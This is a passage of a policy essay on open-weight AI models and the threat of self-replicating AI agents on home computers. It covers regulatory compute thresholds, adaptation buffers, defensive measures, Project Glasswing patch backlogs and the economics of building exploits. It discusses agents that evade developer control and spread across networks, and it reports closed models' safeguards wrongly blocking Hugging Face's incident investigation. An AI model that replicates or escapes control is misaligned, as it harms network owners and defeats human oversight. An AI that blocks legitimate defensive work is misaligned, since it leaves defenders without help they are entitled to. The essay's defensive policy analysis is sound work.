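The best-known defensive use of open-weight models followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to CBS News, the company first tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company switched to open-weight models. An industry letter published that month argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Cisco has since released open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code.

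Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more expertise than a hospital. The incident also shows that staged access has to include defenders before an emergency, or they will need an open model during one.

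Researchers need open weights as well. AISI uses them for some of its safety work, and most of the testing procedure above would be impossible without them.

Open models also give their users independence, because nobody can change or withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* makes the same point about countries, which would otherwise depend on suppliers that a foreign government could order to cut them off. Open models are often cheaper too. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

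Few of the people involved want a complete ban on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, but it opposes a blanket ban and supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Hindustan Times objects that Anthropic's preferred remedies, including chip controls and mandatory testing, favour companies that already own the computing power. Open-weight models also serve commercial interests, since Nvidia sells more chips, to more customers, if many companies run their own models.

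Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a political case for not campaigning against open weights now, although it says they probably won't last. It argues that governments rarely act before a disaster and usually overreact after one, so people should use their influence to push for early action only where the first disaster would come too late to learn from. It says criminal hacking doesn't meet that condition because governments would step in long before it became unbearable. It also predicts that closed models will stay about six months ahead, which would leave time to prepare.

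Whether replication meets the condition depends on whether Ngo or Segerie is right about the first outbreak. Ngo argues that it would do limited damage and prompt governments to act, and Segerie that it would be too late to act by then. Waiting is also riskier for open weights than for most products, because a ban passed after an outbreak would stop new models but leave the old ones on people's computers.

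Withholding only the models that cross a stated threshold keeps most of the benefits of release, since companies, researchers and defenders can still use the models below it. They do lose useful capabilities when a model is withheld. The skills an agent needs to replicate are largely those of a good system administrator or security tester, so a developer can't easily remove them without making the model worse at that work. This loss seems justified for the first consumer-sized model to cross the threshold, when withholding it still gains time. It becomes harder to justify with every comparable model that somebody else publishes.

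### Which laws reach small models

Most current rules apply to large models or large companies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. A common estimate of the computing involved is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

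Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a model that uses all of its 27 billion weights on that much text would take about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the EU figure. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion weights at a time would need only about 6 per cent of the EU figure. The 27-billion model would reach the EU figure at 62 trillion tokens.

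Epoch AI found in 2025 that training text per active weight in open-weight models had been growing 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, going from 36 to 62 trillion tokens would take about six months, so some small models of 2026 may already be above the threshold. The presumption would then cover them because of how much text they were trained on, while a mixture-of-experts model with the same ability to replicate would stay well below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities, and that power is probably more useful here.

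California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 27-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on over 600 trillion tokens to reach that compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers of frontier models.

These laws could still help identify when the window starts. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, and it requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A state office might therefore learn that an internal model has crossed the threshold even if the public can't see it, but the office would still have to tell the people who build defences.

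The White House has a voluntary framework for checking frontier models for cyber risk. Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* ("The victory of open weights") reports that a decision of 4 August limited the new checks to closed models and exempted all open ones, including foreign ones, after more than 270 companies and organisations objected to restrictions.

A rule meant for the end of the window would have to depend on what a model can do. It could require anyone who publishes weights, whatever the model's size, to run a standard replication test first and withhold any model that passes. The computing for the test costs around $14,000, which wouldn't exclude many serious developers, though a university group might struggle with the rest of the work. Enforcing the rule would be harder. Alibaba makes most of the strongest small models, and a European or American rule could much more easily stop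 the company from selling a model in those markets than stop people there from downloading one.

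## Preparing defences before local models catch up

Cautious developers can delay the day when a home computer runs a replicating agent, but they probably can't prevent it, so what defenders do in the meantime matters a lot. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this time an adaptation buffer. She argues that people should use it to prepare for a dangerous capability instead of trying to stop its spread permanently. Some defenders had a trial run in 2026, when they got the strongest hacking models months before comparable open-weight models came out, but they found flaws far faster than they fixed them.

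### Adaptation buffers

Toner argues that a government can keep track of the most capable models at any given time by watching the few companies that can afford to train them. Keeping a fixed level of ability away from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets harder every year because reaching that level keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

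The argument applies directly to the replication threshold because that threshold is a fixed level of ability. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs require enriched uranium, which is physically scarce. Copying a 15 GB model file doesn't require any comparably scarce material.

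Toner's buffer is close to the warning window, except that it starts when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. In her view, people can therefore lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and by temporarily delaying their open release.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already worked out a general framework for such preparation. They describe a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy tries to change the first two steps. Adaptation takes them as given and works on the other three:

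- avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly
- defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm
- remedy limits the damage that follows

Against a replicating agent, identity checks on people who rent servers would count as avoidance, fixing software flaws as defence, and restoring computers from clean backups as remedy. Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure the results. They warn that people can understand a danger long before they act on it, as they did for decades with smoking. They add that because widely available models lag behind the frontier, defenders with frontier models might fix flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

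### The case for non-proliferation

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She accepts most of the reasoning behind such proposals, which is that AI may make very destructive attacks easier, some people will attempt them, current defences can't reliably stop them, and a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people.

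If that is right, even very good defences may not be enough. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Replication makes the problem worse if Segerie is right that one surviving copy can start the spread again.

Toner concedes that adaptation could fail if progress is very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. A replicating agent could involve both problems, since a person may launch it deliberately and then lose control of it. Her argument is therefore more convincing about the launch than about what the agent does afterwards.

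The two sides often want similar things. Toner finds that many people who call for non-proliferation, when pressed, want to hold back open releases for a year or two while defenders prepare, and she supports such a delay. If the lag is six months and defenders need nine months to respond, a three-month delay would let them finish just in time, provided they started on the day the frontier model crossed the threshold. If they did not prepare, the delay would only postpone the problem.

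They disagree about what should happen when the delay ends. Keeping a consumer-sized model off home computers indefinitely would mean inspecting what people run on their own machines. Toner is probably right that this would be invasive and ineffective.

### Measures that could slow a replicating agent

There is reasonable evidence on how long patching takes. The other times in this table are rough judgements.

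| Measure | Time needed | Effect on an agent running on its owner's home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Hours to begin fixing a flaw at a well-staffed company, about a week between browser releases, months or years on neglected systems | Protects other computers from it |
| Network segmentation | Probably months for a large company | Limits how far it can spread inside a company |
| Watching for large transfers and unexpected GPU use | Probably weeks where monitoring already exists | None, though it can reveal copies on other people's computers |
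| Customer checks by cloud companies | Probably months | None, though they can stop it from renting more computers |
| Joint incident response across borders | Possibly years for formal agreements | Can lead the police to the computer |

None of the measures in the table stops someone from starting an agent on their own computer. Most make it harder for that agent to spread, and incident response can reach the original computer only after someone has traced it.

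Patching is less effective against an agent than against older worms. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws it used was enough to stop it. An agent that fails with one attack can try another, as Guan and colleagues point out, so defenders have to fix many flaws to make it much less likely to succeed. Defenders have struggled even against worms with fixed attacks. A fix for the flaw behind WannaCry had been available for months when NotPetya used the same flaw later that year and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

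The delay usually comes after someone has written the fix. Mozilla's engineers began putting fixes into Firefox within hours of receiving Anthropic's first reports, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. But companies often have to test a patch to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many patches require downtime, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes. Attackers don't have to wait for this. Digital Today cites a Google report of attacks on two programs about 10 and 20 hours after their flaws were disclosed.

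Segmentation divides a network so that a computer in one part can't freely connect to computers in another. If the Toronto team had divided its 33 machines into three isolated groups of 11, each copy of the worm could have reached only 10 other machines instead of 32. Separating the machines with GPUs would also have helped, because most copies depended on a model running elsewhere. Guan and colleagues recommend segmentation and "zero trust", in which computers verify every connection even when it comes from inside the network. They also suggest adapting their own agent to find and fix weaknesses.

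Companies could watch for large transfers, because few office computers need to receive a 15 GB file from a colleague's machine. An agent might send the file slowly to avoid attention, but at 1 GB a day each copy would take 15 days, giving defenders more time.

On a home computer, the operating system could warn the owner when an unfamiliar program has filled the graphics card's memory for hours. Most of these warnings would be false alarms, because many people run models on purpose, but the owner could quickly tell whether they had started the program themselves. An owner who had launched the agent would ignore the warning.

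Customer checks by cloud companies would probably have stopped the models tested in AISI's *RepliBench*, all of which failed a simple check. These checks are less effective when a person passes them on the agent's behalf. They also need wide adoption, because an agent refused by some companies can go to one that doesn't check.

Incident response has to cross borders because copies in one country can restart an outbreak that another country has stopped. This cooperation is at an early stage. Brookings, an American think tank, has run an unofficial dialogue on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019, and its members have explored whether the United States and China could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups. Investigators could sensibly start by exchanging contacts, agreeing on how to share evidence or running a joint exercise, since none of these needs a treaty.

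### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported about 50 partners. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. The first partners had nearly five months before Z.ai published the weights of the roughly comparable GLM-5.3 in late August.

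This tests the open-weight window, which closes earlier than the one for home computers. GLM-5.3, like GLM-5.2, is far too large for one graphics card. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, and the blogger jyn estimates that the hardware to run it costs roughly $6,000 to $9,500. A determined individual could buy this hardware, but few people already have it at home.

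Mozilla made good use of the time. It first worked with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to fix 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found with the later Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. But Mozilla is unusually well prepared, because it employs security engineers and can send updates directly to users. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits much better techniques for steering the models and filtering out false reports, so access to a strong model only partly explains Mozilla's success.

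Results for other open-source software look much worse. In an early count, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) found that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them. By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, or about 0.6 per cent, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since September.

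These figures probably make the project look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that VulnCheck had partly misread the data. The record covers only flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, so it leaves out any that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Outsiders can't check how many of those there were. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks people to trust its claims without releasing the details.

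Still, Anthropic wrote in May that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Small teams of maintainers, many of them volunteers, must do much of that work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that its private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was getting roughly 70 security messages a month, up from about nine. Many reports were also wrong or unimportant. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

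Governments and companies responded mostly after the backlog had formed. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a programme to receive reports of flaws and coordinate fixes. Starting in May, industry groups launched at least five projects to help maintainers. One of them, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java software since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. That is nearly twice the total in Anthropic's record, but the companies committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to it. If they had set up Lightwell before Mythos Preview existed, it could have started on the backlog in April.

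### Do better models outweigh slow patching?

Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for about $1,000 each from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. That price excludes most of the more than $100,000 the team spent on the Firefox research, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

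One way to think about that balance is to ask how many of the flaws that attackers could use are actually gone from people's computers:

share closed = share found × share fixed × share installed

If defenders find 80 per cent of the flaws, developers fix half of those, and owners install 60 per cent of the fixes, then 24 per cent of the flaws are closed. A perfect flaw-finding model would raise that figure only to 30 per cent, while getting owners to install 90 per cent of the fixes would raise it to 36. Frontier models have mostly increased the share of flaws found. They can also write patches, which helps developers fix more of those flaws, but they do little to get owners such as hospitals to restart their servers and install the fixes.

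Mozilla is more optimistic, arguing that attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw while defenders had to find them all. If a model makes every flaw easy to find, that advantage shrinks, and defenders can eventually find and fix them all.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, available only to approved customers, provides evidence for both views. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated all 81 flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. So defenders with the best model could still find serious flaws first. But Mozilla had already spent most of the year checking Firefox with earlier frontier models, and the new model still found these 81. When open-weight models match GPT-6 Cyber, attackers will be able to use them to look for any flaws that remain.

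The aftermath of two serious PHP flaws disclosed in October is more encouraging for defenders. PHP runs on about 69 per cent of websites whose programming language is identifiable, and many sites patch slowly, yet *php2shell*, by the security company Hacktron, found no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks by 26 October. Hacktron also gave five models an existing exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different website. Both closed models succeeded within about six and a half hours, and all three open-weight models failed. This suggests that the lag still protects slow patchers to some extent, although Hacktron tested only one website.

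Hacktron also suggests that criminals hold back because stolen data is hard to sell and they could go to prison. Neither reason would restrain a replicating agent much once someone had launched it, since it doesn't need a buyer to copy itself.

A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from some recent Firefox and Windows patches, and Axios reports that the slowest Windows exploit took under six hours. Building exploits from patches used to require scarce expertise, which gave people time to update. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes that time is now mostly gone.

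Whether a fix reduces the danger therefore depends on how quickly people install it. Suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw if no fix is published, but will certainly exploit it once one is. If 20 per cent of computers don't get the fix in time, publishing it doubles the expected number of exposed computers. If better open-weight models raise the attackers' chance to 50 per cent, publishing the fix cuts the expected number by more than half. Slow patching is a reason to speed up installation, but a weak reason to leave flaws unfixed while open-weight models are improving.

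Browser makers have started to act on this. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, though Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. On 29 October Mozilla set out plans to time some fixes so that attackers can't easily combine several of them (Thomas, *Firefox*).

Organisations may eventually use AI agents to write and install their own patches without waiting for the software's maker. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) calls this the "self-healing network". Organisations would still have to test the patches to avoid breaking their systems. Home users are unlikely to do any of this, so their protection depends mainly on automatic updates. An agent small enough to run on a consumer GPU would probably have its best chance of replicating on old computers and household devices that no longer receive updates.
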